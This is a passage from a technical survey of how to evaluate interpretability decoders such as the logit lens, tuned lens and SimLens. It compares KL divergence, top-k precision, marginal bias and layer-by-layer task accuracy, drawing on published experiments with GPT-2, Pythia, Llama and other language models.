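$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37\ \text{nats}.$$

Anyone relying on the lens would conclude that the model was undecided twice, when it strongly favoured "yes" and then strongly favoured "no".

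A lens can predict text better than the model does only because the text doesn't follow the model's probabilities. If the tokens were sampled from the model's own distribution, no lens could predict them better than the model on average.

### KL divergence and its direction

Here $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q$ is the lens's. The divergence from the model to the lens, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, weights each token by the model's probability. It is large when the lens assigns very little probability to a token that is likely under the model. The opposite divergence, $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights each token by the lens's probability and is large when tokens that are likely under the lens have almost no probability under the model. In the example above, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.37 nats and $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.51 nats.

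*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) fits lenses on a set of yes-or-no questions, using the same direction as the original tuned lens, from the model to the lens.

KL divergence is not a distance, and treating it as one can mislead. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist plotted the divergence between GPT-2's final distribution and the distribution the logit lens decoded at each layer. It was very large for the raw input, dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly, as if the model discarded its input at once and moved steadily towards the output. After readers objected, nostalgebraist added a plot that compared each layer with the input instead. It still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one.

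One objection to KL divergence is that it is asymmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose three distributions give "yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.14 nats from the first to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third, but 0.51 from the first to the third. Adding up the divergences between neighbouring layers therefore doesn't give the total change.

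### Measures based on the top token

**Top-1 agreement** is the share of positions at which the lens and the model rank the same token first. It is easy to interpret, but it scores a near miss the same as an unrelated token. nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final top token at each layer, which shows whether that token is already among the leading candidates.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, introduced two measures that start from the lens's top token, $t_q=\arg\max_v q(v)$:

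$$\text{Precision@}k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_q \text{ is among the model's } k \text{ likeliest tokens}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad \text{Surprisal}=-\log p(t_q).$$

Both are averages over many positions. Precision@1 is top-1 agreement. For larger $k$, Precision@$k$ measures how often the lens's top token is among the model's top $k$, whereas nostalgebraist's rank is where the model's top token falls in the lens's ranking. For example, if the model ranks "Paris" first and "the" eighth, a lens that ranks "the" first counts as a match under Precision@10 even if it ranks "Paris" five-thousandth.

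Surprisal ordinarily means the negative log-probability of the token that actually occurs. Yom Din and colleagues use it for the model's negative log-probability of the token that the lens ranks first, so it doesn't depend on which token actually occurs in the text. Even a perfect lens doesn't bring this measure to zero. If the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.3, the lowest possible Surprisal at that position is 1.20 nats. Average Surprisal should therefore be reported alongside the lowest average possible for that model.

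The measures can disagree widely. In an invented example, the model gives "big" a probability of 0.5, "large" 0.4 and "old" 0.1. Lens A gives the same words 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and lens B gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Measure | Lens A | Lens B | Better lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from model to lens (nats) | 0.02 | 1.37 | A |
| KL from lens to model (nats) | 0.02 | 0.60 | A |
| Precision@1 | 0 | 1 | B |
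| Precision@2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Surprisal (nats) | 0.92 | 0.69 | B |

Lens A's probabilities are close to the model's, but it reverses the order of two near-synonyms. Lens B ranks the correct token first but gives very little probability to "large", which the model might have produced. Precision@$k$ and Surprisal can't detect Lens B's error because they ignore the lens's confidence. Dividing all of a lens's scores by a temperature changes its KL divergence from the model but leaves its Precision@$k$ and Surprisal unchanged. These two metrics can therefore show whether an overconfident lens ranks tokens well, but not whether its probabilities match the model's.

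### Results from 2023 and 2024

Yom Din and colleagues tested these measures on linear shortcuts, which they developed at the same time as the tuned lens. A shortcut is a matrix that turns a state at one layer into an estimate of the state at a later one. For a jump to the final layer, they chose it by least squares:

$$A_\ell=\arg\min_A\sum_s\big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)}-h_L^{(s)}\big\|^2.$$

This needs much less computation than training the tuned lens. It also has a different target, because it weights errors in all coordinates of the final state equally, regardless of how much each coordinate affects the output.

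They fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, using the states at one random position in each, and scored them on 3,000 more. On the 48-layer GPT-2, Precision@1 in the early layers was between 28 and 45%, Precision@5 between 52 and 74%, and Precision@10 between 62 and 82%. Up to layer 44, Precision@1 was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the logit lens. Surprisal was also substantially lower. When they repeated the test on four sizes of GPT-2 and plotted the scores against relative depth, the curves largely overlapped.

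The advantage was larger on BERT, a model that fills in masked words. In its first ten layers, the untransformed readings had a precision close to zero at every $k$, while the shortcuts had a precision between 8% and 52%. Yom Din and colleagues also took 50 sentences and checked by hand whether BERT's top five candidates at every layer fitted grammatically. The candidates fitted 85.4% of the time with the shortcuts and 52.8% without them.

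Precision@10 somewhat overstates how well early layers are decoded. A decoder that always returned "the" would be scored correct whenever "the" was among the model's ten most likely tokens, and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that common tokens also inflate rank scores. Yom Din and colleagues don't report a score for such a constant guess, so it is unclear how much of the 62 to 82% depends on the hidden state. Their comparison with the logit lens can't replace that baseline, because a lens that returns rare tokens in early layers would score below a constant guess.

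Top-1 agreement is the natural standard for early exit, which saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once the prediction looks settled. Yom Din and colleagues stopped when the gap between the two highest probabilities was large enough. At 95% agreement with the full model, the shortcuts saved about 3.3 layers on average on a 24-layer GPT-2, and the untransformed states saved about 1.4. On a 24-layer BERT, the savings were 4.8 and 3.5 layers. These savings are modest given how often the early layers already have the right token, because early exit also requires identifying which early predictions are right.

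Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used Precision@1 and Surprisal to evaluate a different kind of decoder. They ran the model on a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, in the pattern "cat → cat; blue → blue". Partway through the layers, they replaced the state at the prompt's last position with the state under study, then ran the remaining layers. The pattern encourages the model to output the token that the inserted state represents.

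They compared this decoder with the logit lens and the fitted map on text from the Pile, using LLaMA2-13B, Vicuna-13B, GPT-J-6B and Pythia-12B. From layer 10 upwards, the new decoder did better than the other two on both measures in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% between layers 18 and 22. All three methods did worse in the first ten layers, where the new decoder only matched the logit lens and the fitted map did slightly better than either.

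Two features of the comparison limit what can be concluded about the tuned lens. First, the baseline that Ghandeharioun and colleagues call a tuned lens is a least-squares fit to the final state with an added constant, which makes it closer to a linear shortcut than to the lens of Belrose and colleagues. Second, the new decoder runs many of the model's own layers after the state is inserted. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, those layers can add information that the state did not hold, although none of it can come from the original prompt. Higher agreement could therefore come from a stronger decoder as well as from a more accurate reading of the state.

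### When the top token settles before the distribution

More recent papers often report both KL divergence and overlap between the leading tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the logit lens and a tuned variant to protein models, whose vocabulary consists mainly of amino acids. The top prediction was often fixed well before the last layer, while the divergence from the final distribution kept falling. The last layers were still adjusting the probabilities of the other candidates, which top-1 agreement alone would miss.

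Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. They compared the lens's output distribution with the model's using KL divergence and the overlap between their top five tokens. Both measures began to improve markedly around the middle of the network, and they concluded that the second half mostly refines the distribution for the current token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) used the same two measures across the Qwen-2.5 family, including versions trained for long written reasoning.

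Logit lens agreement curves alone can't show when a prediction begins to form. The lens decodes early states poorly, so a sudden rise in agreement at mid-depth could mean that the coordinates have started to match those of the final layer. Csordás and colleagues have stronger evidence for their conclusion because they also skipped layers, a test that uses no lens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model at earlier token positions barely affected the computation at later ones, while skipping one in the first half had a much larger effect.

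### Marginal bias

KL divergence at single positions doesn't distinguish a lens that errs in a different way each time from one that always underrates the same tokens. To isolate the second kind of error, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token $v$ over all positions in the data before comparing the two distributions:

$$\bar p(v)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N p_t(v),\qquad \bar q_\ell(v)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N q_{\ell,t}(v),\qquad \text{bias}_\ell=D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell).$$

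The lens is unbiased at layer $\ell$ if the two averages are equal for every token. Averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so the bias cannot exceed the average of the position-by-position divergences. In the "yes" and "no" example, the model's and the lens's probabilities for "yes" both average 0.5, so the bias is zero even though the lens is 0.37 nats from the model at each position.

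On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found a logit-lens bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though they ran the model's real last layer before decoding. The bias is a KL divergence, which in bits is an average base-2 logarithm of a probability ratio. The lens's token probabilities were therefore too low by a factor of 16 to 32, in the geometric average weighted by the model's own probabilities. The bias lasted until the very end of the network. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, a factor of about 1.005.

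That comparison also shows that a low bias proves little. Pythia 12B has 75 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M and predicts text much better, yet the two are nearly unbiased relative to each other because both have learned how common each token is.

The tuned lens had a much lower bias, and its training objective explains why. Suppose a lens could add a free constant $c_v$ to the score of each token. The derivative of its training loss with respect to that constant would be

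$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_v}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big]=\bar q_\ell(v)-\bar p(v),$$

which is zero only when the averages match. Training would therefore continue until the bias was gone. The actual tuned lens has less freedom, because its constant vector $b_\ell$ has one entry per coordinate of the hidden state instead of one per token, so it can remove most of the bias but not necessarily all of it.

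### Why predictable bias rules out belief updating

Belrose and colleagues argue that the logit lens's bias means its outputs from layer to layer can't be read as a belief that changes as evidence comes in. If a rational forecaster expects to raise a probability tomorrow, she should raise it today. Her current probability should therefore equal the average of what she expects to believe later, and her future revisions should have no predictable direction.

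A forecaster whose average probability for a token differs from the token's frequency will lose money to anyone who notices and bets accordingly. Suppose the logit lens at some layer gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while "the" makes up 5% of the text. If tickets that pay a dollar when the next token is "the" are priced at the lens's probabilities, they cost one cent and return five cents on average. Someone who buys a ticket at every position, without reading the context, gains an average of four cents per ticket, so their expected profit grows without limit as the text gets longer.

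The argument also assumes that the model's average predictions roughly match the text, because the bets depend on the text but marginal bias compares the lens with the model. This assumption holds for GPT-2. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found a KL divergence of only 0.14 between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training corpus.

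A token's probability may rise across the model's layers for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If the probability of "the" rises from 1% to 5% on average over all text, only a departure from that pattern in a particular sentence could be evidence that the model has computed anything specific to that sentence.

Removing the marginal bias is necessary for the belief reading but not sufficient, because it defeats only the bets that ignore context. A lens could overrate "the" after verbs and underrate it after prepositions, with the errors cancelling overall. A bettor who saw the hidden state could still profit. To prevent that, the lens would have to satisfy

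$$q_\ell(v\mid h_\ell)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(v)\mid h_\ell\big],$$

so that its probability equals the average final probability over all the contexts that produce that state. This is exactly what minimising $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ would give if the decoder could be any function of the state. Minimising the opposite divergence would give a normalised geometric average instead, and the bettor could exploit that. The tuned lens uses the right direction, but as an affine map it can only approximate the ideal.

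### Common tokens in early readings

A nearly unbiased lens can still rank the same few tokens first almost every time. A lens that ignores the hidden state and always returns the model's average distribution has no marginal bias, but if "the" is the most likely token in that distribution, at 5%, the lens ranks it first at every position. The common tokens that Gupta and colleagues found at the top of Pythia-6.9B's first-layer readings could therefore appear because there is almost no usable information at that layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as early layers making "statistical guesses". About 80% of these common first-layer guesses changed by the final layer, as did almost all of the rare ones.

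Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens had created the pattern. The logit lens raised this concern because its top-ranked tokens at early layers were mostly outside the thousand most frequent. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failure to decode early states and to the large number of rare tokens. Still, the two lenses gave opposite results for the early layers when applied to the same states.

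The first test compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens and the logit lens with its average at the final layer, using four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B. The tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. So the tuned lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. But the match doesn't show where the tuned lens's predictions of common tokens come from, since training on KL divergence pushes its averages towards the final layer's whatever the hidden state contains.

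KL divergence weights tokens by their probability, so frequent tokens contribute most to the loss, and a lens might learn to translate only those. In a second test, Gupta and colleagues retrained the tuned lens twice with the original code, once unchanged and once with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. They intended the lens to update on "the" about as often as on a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th by frequency. The cut was, if anything, larger than this required, since "the" makes up 4 to 5% of the corpus and a thousandth of this is about 0.0045%, compared with an average of roughly 0.02% for tokens in that range.

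On Pythia-6.9B, "the" remained the second most common top reading in the early layers after reweighting. Tokens naturally as rare as the reweighted "the" came top far less often. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the readings reflect information in the early states and not a bias of the lens. They added that every layer's map is trained with the same loss, yet common tokens dominate only in the early layers.

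The experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that "the" comes top because its own term dominates the loss. It leaves open a less direct effect of training, because it reduced the weight of only one token and left the other common ones at full strength. Kobayashi and colleagues found that GPT-2's output vectors encode word frequency along a shared direction. In GPT-2 small, a token vector's position along that direction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. If Pythia has a similar direction, a lens that learns to favour "of", "and" and "a" will also raise "the", however little weight "the" has in the loss. The result is weak evidence for this effect, because if the reduced weight applied to just one term of the divergence, the best constant guess would give "the" about a thousandth of its normal share, too little to rank first as it did.

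Common tokens can also come from parts of the readout that retraining doesn't touch. GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding a learned constant vector $\beta$, so the scores split into two parts:

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(h)=W_U\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{h-\text{mean}(h)}{\text{std}(h)}\Big)+W_U\,\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The second part is the same for every input and every layer. Kobayashi and colleagues removed $\beta$ from GPT-2 and measured how far its average prediction then moved from the corpus frequencies. In the small model the KL divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83, and in the medium model to 0.34. In the two largest it reached only 0.17.

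Both the logit lens and the tuned lens apply this constant at every layer, so some of the preference for common tokens comes from the readout, not the state. The constant can't be the whole explanation, because the logit lens also includes it but still returns mostly rare tokens at early layers, and Llama3-8B shows the tuned-lens pattern although its final normalisation adds no constant. The tuned lens's own vector $b_\ell$ could produce the same effect in any model.

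A more direct test would give the tuned lens the average early-layer state, which contains nothing specific to any prompt. If "the" still ranked first by a similar margin, its appearance in ordinary early readings would be weak evidence of how the model had processed the prompt.

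## Task accuracy, layer by layer

Perplexity and agreement are usually averaged over running text, where most tokens matter little to an investigator. Questions with known answers give a more direct test. An investigator can decode the state at the end of each question at every layer and count how often the lens returns the right answer. The count depends heavily on which tokens the lens may choose from. Like perplexity, it compares the lens's answer with the right answer rather than with the model's answer.

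### Which answers the lens may choose from

A multiple-choice prompt lists the options under labels such as A to D and stops just before the answer. The prompts in *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) end with "The correct option is: (", so the next token should be a label. The lens decodes the state at the prompt's last position.

Researchers mark the result in two ways. Under full-vocabulary scoring, the right label must outrank every other token. Under candidate scoring, it must outrank only the other allowed labels. Write $z_{\ell,i}(v)$ for the score that the lens at layer $\ell$ gives token $v$ on question $i$, $y_i$ for the right answer, $\mathcal V$ for the vocabulary and $\mathcal S$ for the allowed answers. Then

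$$\text{Acc}^{\text{full}}_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V} z_{\ell,i}(v)=y_i\Big],\qquad \text{Acc}^{\text{cand}}_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal S} z_{\ell,i}(v)=y_i\Big].$$

Suppose the right answer is "yes", and a middle layer gives "the" a score of 9, "yes" 5 and "no" 3. The decoded answer is wrong under full-vocabulary scoring, because "the" has the highest score, but right under candidate scoring, which compares only "yes" and "no". The layer's state favours "yes" over "no" by 2 points in both cases.

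Full-vocabulary accuracy can never be the higher of the two, and it is a product of two rates:

$$\text{Acc}^{\text{full}}_\ell=P(\text{top token is an allowed answer})\times P(\text{it is right}\mid\text{it is allowed}).$$

The first rate measures whether the lens returns something in the format of an answer, and only the second concerns the question itself. The two can rise at different depths. When Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B, the allowed answers usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the choice among them came later.

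Chance accuracy also differs between the protocols. It is 25% for a random guess among four options and nearly zero for one from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

A weakness of candidate scoring is that a lens may prefer one label whatever the question. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia's middle layers favoured "A". On a sentiment task, the average reading favoured "positive" until the last layer. A lens that always answers "A" is right on every question whose answer is A, so its accuracy can be well above chance if the answers are unbalanced. For example, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) reported that always answering "yes" is right about 62% of the time on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage.

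Calibrated accuracy is one way to correct for a lens's bias toward a particular label. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) adopted it from earlier work. With two labels, a reading counts as correct if the right label's probability exceeds that label's median over the dataset. With $k$ labels, the threshold is the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile. For example, if a lens gives "True" a probability of 0.7 on every false statement and 0.9 on every true one, it always ranks "True" first and scores 50% on a balanced set. Its calibrated accuracy is 100%, because the probabilities separate the two classes.

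Calibration assumes balanced classes. On BoolQ, a threshold at the median would assign "yes" to half of the questions, but the correct answer is "yes" for 62%, so even a perfect lens could score no more than 88%. Calibrated accuracy measures whether the state separates the answers, not how often a lens ranks the right answer first, so it is better suited to studying what information is present than what the model will output.

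The choice of answer labels can also affect measured accuracy. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal applied the logit lens with candidate scoring to 100 science questions from the QASC dataset, labelling the same options in three ways. At layer 25 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 70% with letters, 73% with Arabic numerals and 57% with Roman numerals. At the last layer, it was 72%, 75% and 77% respectively. Each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so the smaller gaps mean little. But someone who tested only Roman numerals would have concluded that the model reaches its answer considerably later.

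### SimLens

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Early-Exit Algorithm for Large Language Models*, proposed a decoder designed for answering questions from middle layers. They first called it SPADE, and renamed it SimLens in a 2026 revision. SimLens runs the layers that the logit lens skips, but on only two tokens:

1. Run the whole prompt through the first $\ell$ layers.
2. Keep the states of the start token (a marker placed before every text) and of the last prompt token, and discard the rest.
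3. Run these two states through the remaining layers.
4. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to the last prompt token's state, and read the answer.

With $s$ for the start token, $a$ for the last prompt token and $T_{\ell\to L}$ for the layers after $\ell$:

$$[\tilde h_{L,s},\ \tilde h_{L,a}]=T_{\ell\to L}\big([h_{\ell,s},\ h_{\ell,a}]\big),\qquad \text{SimLens}_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\tilde h_{L,a})\big).$$

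The later layers are meant to translate the state into the final layer's coordinates, as they normally do, without getting any more information from the question. A token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the start token's state is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the question. Zheng and colleagues keep the start token because transformers use it as an anchor, and accuracy falls without it.

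At layer 0, SimLens is equivalent to prompting the model with two tokens, neither of which identifies the question, so its accuracy there is a useful floor. After the last layer, SimLens is identical to the model itself.

Running the remaining layers from every depth would be slow, so Zheng and colleagues also trained an approximation, Linear SimLens. It uses one linear map $M_\ell$ per layer, followed by the model's own readout. The training target $p^{\text{Sim}}_\ell$ is SimLens's distribution at that layer:

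$$\min_{M_\ell}\ \mathbb E\Big[-\sum_v p^{\text{Sim}}_\ell(v)\,\log q_\ell(v)\Big],$$

where $q_\ell$ is the distribution decoded from $M_\ell h_{\ell,a}$. Because the target is fixed, minimising this cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from SimLens to the approximation.

Unlike the tuned lens, Linear SimLens learns to predict an output that excludes any information the later layers would take from the rest of the prompt. Even a perfect Linear SimLens would therefore give a different answer from the model whenever that information changes the model's answer.

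Linear SimLens is meant for early exit. It produces a distribution at regular intervals through the layers, and if the entropy is low enough, the system stops processing the full prompt and SimLens completes the computation with two tokens. Zheng and colleagues tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. They estimated an average speed-up of 1.4 times for one-token answers when accuracy was allowed to fall by at most one percentage point from its best value.

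### Testing the SimLens results

The main tests ran LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, and Vicuna-7B, a chat version of it, on BoolQ, ARC (school science questions) and HeadQA (healthcare questions). On ARC with LLaMA-7B, SimLens's accuracy began to rise at layer 14 and matched the full model's by layer 18. The logit lens's accuracy began to rise only at layer 21 and stayed below SimLens's until layer 28. SimLens was also ahead on the other two datasets. At SimLens's best layer, accuracy averaged 68.4% for SimLens and 25.2% for the logit lens.

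The 43-point gap is not enough to show that the logit lens misses most of what the middle layers hold, because these are full-vocabulary scores. One of the logit lens's results on BoolQ was 0.0%, whereas guessing between "yes" and "no" would be right about half the time. A lens that always chose one of the two would have to be wrong on every question to score zero. The top token was probably neither "yes" nor "no", which made the first factor in the product above zero. Such a score does not show whether the state favoured the right answer. For the same reason, the average of 25.2% is not evidence of chance performance, even though guessing among four options would give about 25%.

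In the revision, Zheng and colleagues used candidate scoring to test two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ARC and BoolQ. SimLens's best layer now scored between 1.1 points below and 0.7 points above the logit lens's best layer.

The change in scoring rule may not explain the whole reduction, because the models and the way of choosing layers also changed. The main comparison used the layer that suited SimLens best. On ARC, a layer between 18 and 20 would favor SimLens, which has reached full accuracy there, while the logit lens's accuracy has not begun to rise. Letting each decoder use its own best layer removes this advantage. Picking the layer after seeing the scores also inflates both results, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting accuracy on another avoids this inflation.

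Zheng and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, to ensure good performance on the datasets. This trains the late layers to turn the end of a question into an allowed label. SimLens runs those layers and the logit lens skips them, so fine-tuning could help SimLens return an answer in the right format even from a state that contains little information about the question. This would raise its full-vocabulary score in particular. SimLens still had a clear advantage on LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, but that test measured perplexity, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning affects accuracy.

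In all four pairings of a newer model with a dataset, SimLens kept a larger advantage at earlier intermediate layers, even with candidate scoring, where answer format doesn't affect the result. So there is good evidence that SimLens can produce the right answer from earlier states than the logit lens can, but little evidence that its best reading is more accurate.

### When early layers are more accurate than the model

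Accuracy at intermediate layers sometimes rises above the model's own accuracy and then falls. Halawi and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by putting wrong answers in the prompt. They used fourteen text-classification datasets, with tasks such as judging a review's sentiment, and placed up to 40 labelled examples before each question. In the misleading version, a fixed rule swapped every label for a different one, so all positive reviews might be labelled "negative". They measured the logit lens's calibrated accuracy against the true labels.

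In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. The two accuracies then separated sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, and accuracy with false examples declined from there, which they call "overthinking". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the separation came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

| Model | False examples: full model | False examples: late layers removed | True examples: full model | True examples: late layers removed |
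|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is large compared with the noise. For the other models, the evidence is mainly that the gains are consistent. Stopping Llama2-7B after layer 19, for instance, beat the full model on all fourteen datasets. The effect also depends on the prompt format. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy rose and then fell with ten of fifteen formats. It did not with four others, and the remaining format gave poor results even with true examples.

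Halawi and colleagues traced part of the decline to attention heads in the late layers that copy labels from earlier examples. Disabling five such heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples on average, while disabling five random heads barely helped. The decline therefore comes partly from the model itself, not only from the lens.

The logit lens decodes some models too poorly for this experiment, so Belrose and colleagues repeated it with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and on GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On SICK, a task with three possible labels, calibrated accuracy on prompts with falsely labeled examples peaked at about 40 to 45% in an early layer, then fell to chance at the last layer. The tuned lens can differ from the final output it was trained to match because the training used ordinary text, in which late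 layers presumably seldom overturn a prediction by copying false labels. On these prompts, it predicts the output that would usually follow, which differs from the model's actual output.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens on character-counting tasks to find the depth at which the model suppresses the correct answer.

The pattern can also appear when nobody is trying to mislead the model. In the candidate-scoring tests of Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0% on BoolQ at full depth, while the logit lens at layer 29 scored 71.9%. Always answering "yes" would score 62%, barely below the full-depth score. If they used all 3,200 questions in BoolQ's development set, the full-depth score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so that small gap could be chance. Weak knowledge probably doesn't explain the low score, since the older LLaMA-7B reached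 83.2% on BoolQ in their early-exit tests.

One possible explanation is that the last three layers push the scores towards the same answer on every question, which would make the model's choice less accurate without removing the information that distinguishes one question from another. Calibrated accuracy could test this, because adding a constant to the difference between the two scores doesn't change which questions lie above the median. If calibrated accuracy were equal at layers 29 and 32, the lens would have gained its nine points by avoiding a bias rather than by decoding information that the model later loses.

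### Why accuracy cannot stand in for agreement

If a lens and its model gave the same answer to every question, they would have the same accuracy. Any difference in accuracy therefore sets a minimum on how often they disagree:

$$\big|\text{Acc}_{\text{lens}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{model}}\big|\ \le\ P(\text{lens and model answer differently}).$$

On BoolQ, the lens at layer 29 must give a different answer from Llama-3.1-8B on at least 8.9% of questions. A higher score than the model's therefore proves that the lens is not matching the model's output, though its reading may still be useful for other purposes.

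The model is wrong on 37.0% of questions and the lens on 28.1%, so they must disagree on at least 8.9%. If they never erred on the same question, they would disagree on 65.1%. Their rate of agreement could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 91%.

Equal accuracies prove just as little. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured the logit lens's accuracy together with the rank it gave to the model's own final answer among the four options. They focused on the layer at which this rank improved most, and argued that the model commits to its answer there. Their averages and standard deviations allow a check. Let $x$ be the rank minus one, so that $x=0$ when the lens puts the model's final answer first. Since $x$ can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3,

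$$P(\text{different answer})=\frac{3\,\mathbb E[x]-\mathbb E[x^2]}{2}+P(x=3).$$

Dropping the last term gives a lower limit on disagreement. The table shows this limit for four of the sixteen model-dataset pairings, each with 100 questions.

| Model and dataset | Layer | Lens accuracy | Model accuracy | Rank of the model's answer (mean ± s.d.) | Answers that differ, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
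| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 87% | 86% | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 41% | 32% | 1.58 ± 0.89 | about 30% |
| Mistral-7B, SuperGPQA | 20 of 32 | 33% | 37% | 1.50 ± 0.69 | about 39% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, MMLU-Pro | 32 of 40 | 45% | 47% | 1.90 ± 1.01 | about 43% |

The results strongly support the claim that Qwen has committed to its answer. For Granite, the lens and the model differ by two points in accuracy but give different answers to more than 40% of questions. Granite's last eight layers evidently change its answers, correcting about as many as they make wrong.

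Research on compressed models had already documented this kind of cancellation. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips", meaning answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In one experiment they dropped the last layers of Llama2-13b, which is close to what the logit lens does. As they dropped more layers, the model's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but flips increased almost linearly.

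They explain the balance by noting that models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a disturbance changes those more easily. One method of storing the weights of Llama2-70b with 4 bits each changed 5.0% of the model's correct answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct, which made up for the losses. Flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and including these raised the count on MMLU by 43%. A test of whether a lens matches the model should include them, since the lens and the model still disagree when they give different wrong answers.

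If per-question answers are missing but full distributions are available, total variation is a rough substitute. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals on the same text. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The factor needed to convert KL divergence into changed tokens varied fourfold across models and texts. Some copies had layers removed, but Felicio didn't test lenses, so the ratio would need checking on them.

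Some studies use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the model's final output, not with the correct answer. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), "logit lens accuracy" is the share of cases in which a layer's top three tokens include the model's final top token. This measure is 100% at the last layer by construction, even if the model answers every question wrong.

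Agreement can also be measured question by question without an answer key. Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of a prompt as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. In Pythia 12B, the model's answers tended to settle later in training on questions with greater prediction depth. Across the eleven tasks they list, the rank correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 with the tuned lens and from −0.34 to 0.62 with the logit lens.

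A usable report of task accuracy gives four numbers at each layer: accuracy among the allowed answers, the score for guessing at random, the score for always giving the most common answer, and the share of questions on which the lens and the model give the same answer. Agreement needs a baseline too, because a lens and a model that are each right on 90% of questions must agree on at least 80%, even if they never err on the same question. Agreement on the questions the model gets wrong is more revealing. With four options, a lens that picked at random would match the model's wrong answer a quarter of the time, and one that always gave the right answer would never match it.

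## Transfer to datasets the decoder was not fitted on

A fitted lens may score well because its map captures how a layer's coordinates relate to the output, in which case it should work on any text. But the map may instead have learned regularities of the fitting text, such as every answer being a letter from A to D, and then it should score poorly on text with a different format. The lens would score well on held-out text from the same source in either case, but scoring it on a dataset it was not fitted on can tell the two apart.

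A lens can transfer poorly even if it hasn't learned a format. An affine lens replaces nonlinear layers, and the best straight-line approximation to a curve depends on which part of the curve it has to fit. Near $x=1$, the line $2x-1$ approximates $x^2$ well, but at $x=3$ it gives 5 instead of 9. Similarly, a map fitted on prose can fail on code if the model's states on code lie in a different region from its states on prose.

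### The transfer gap

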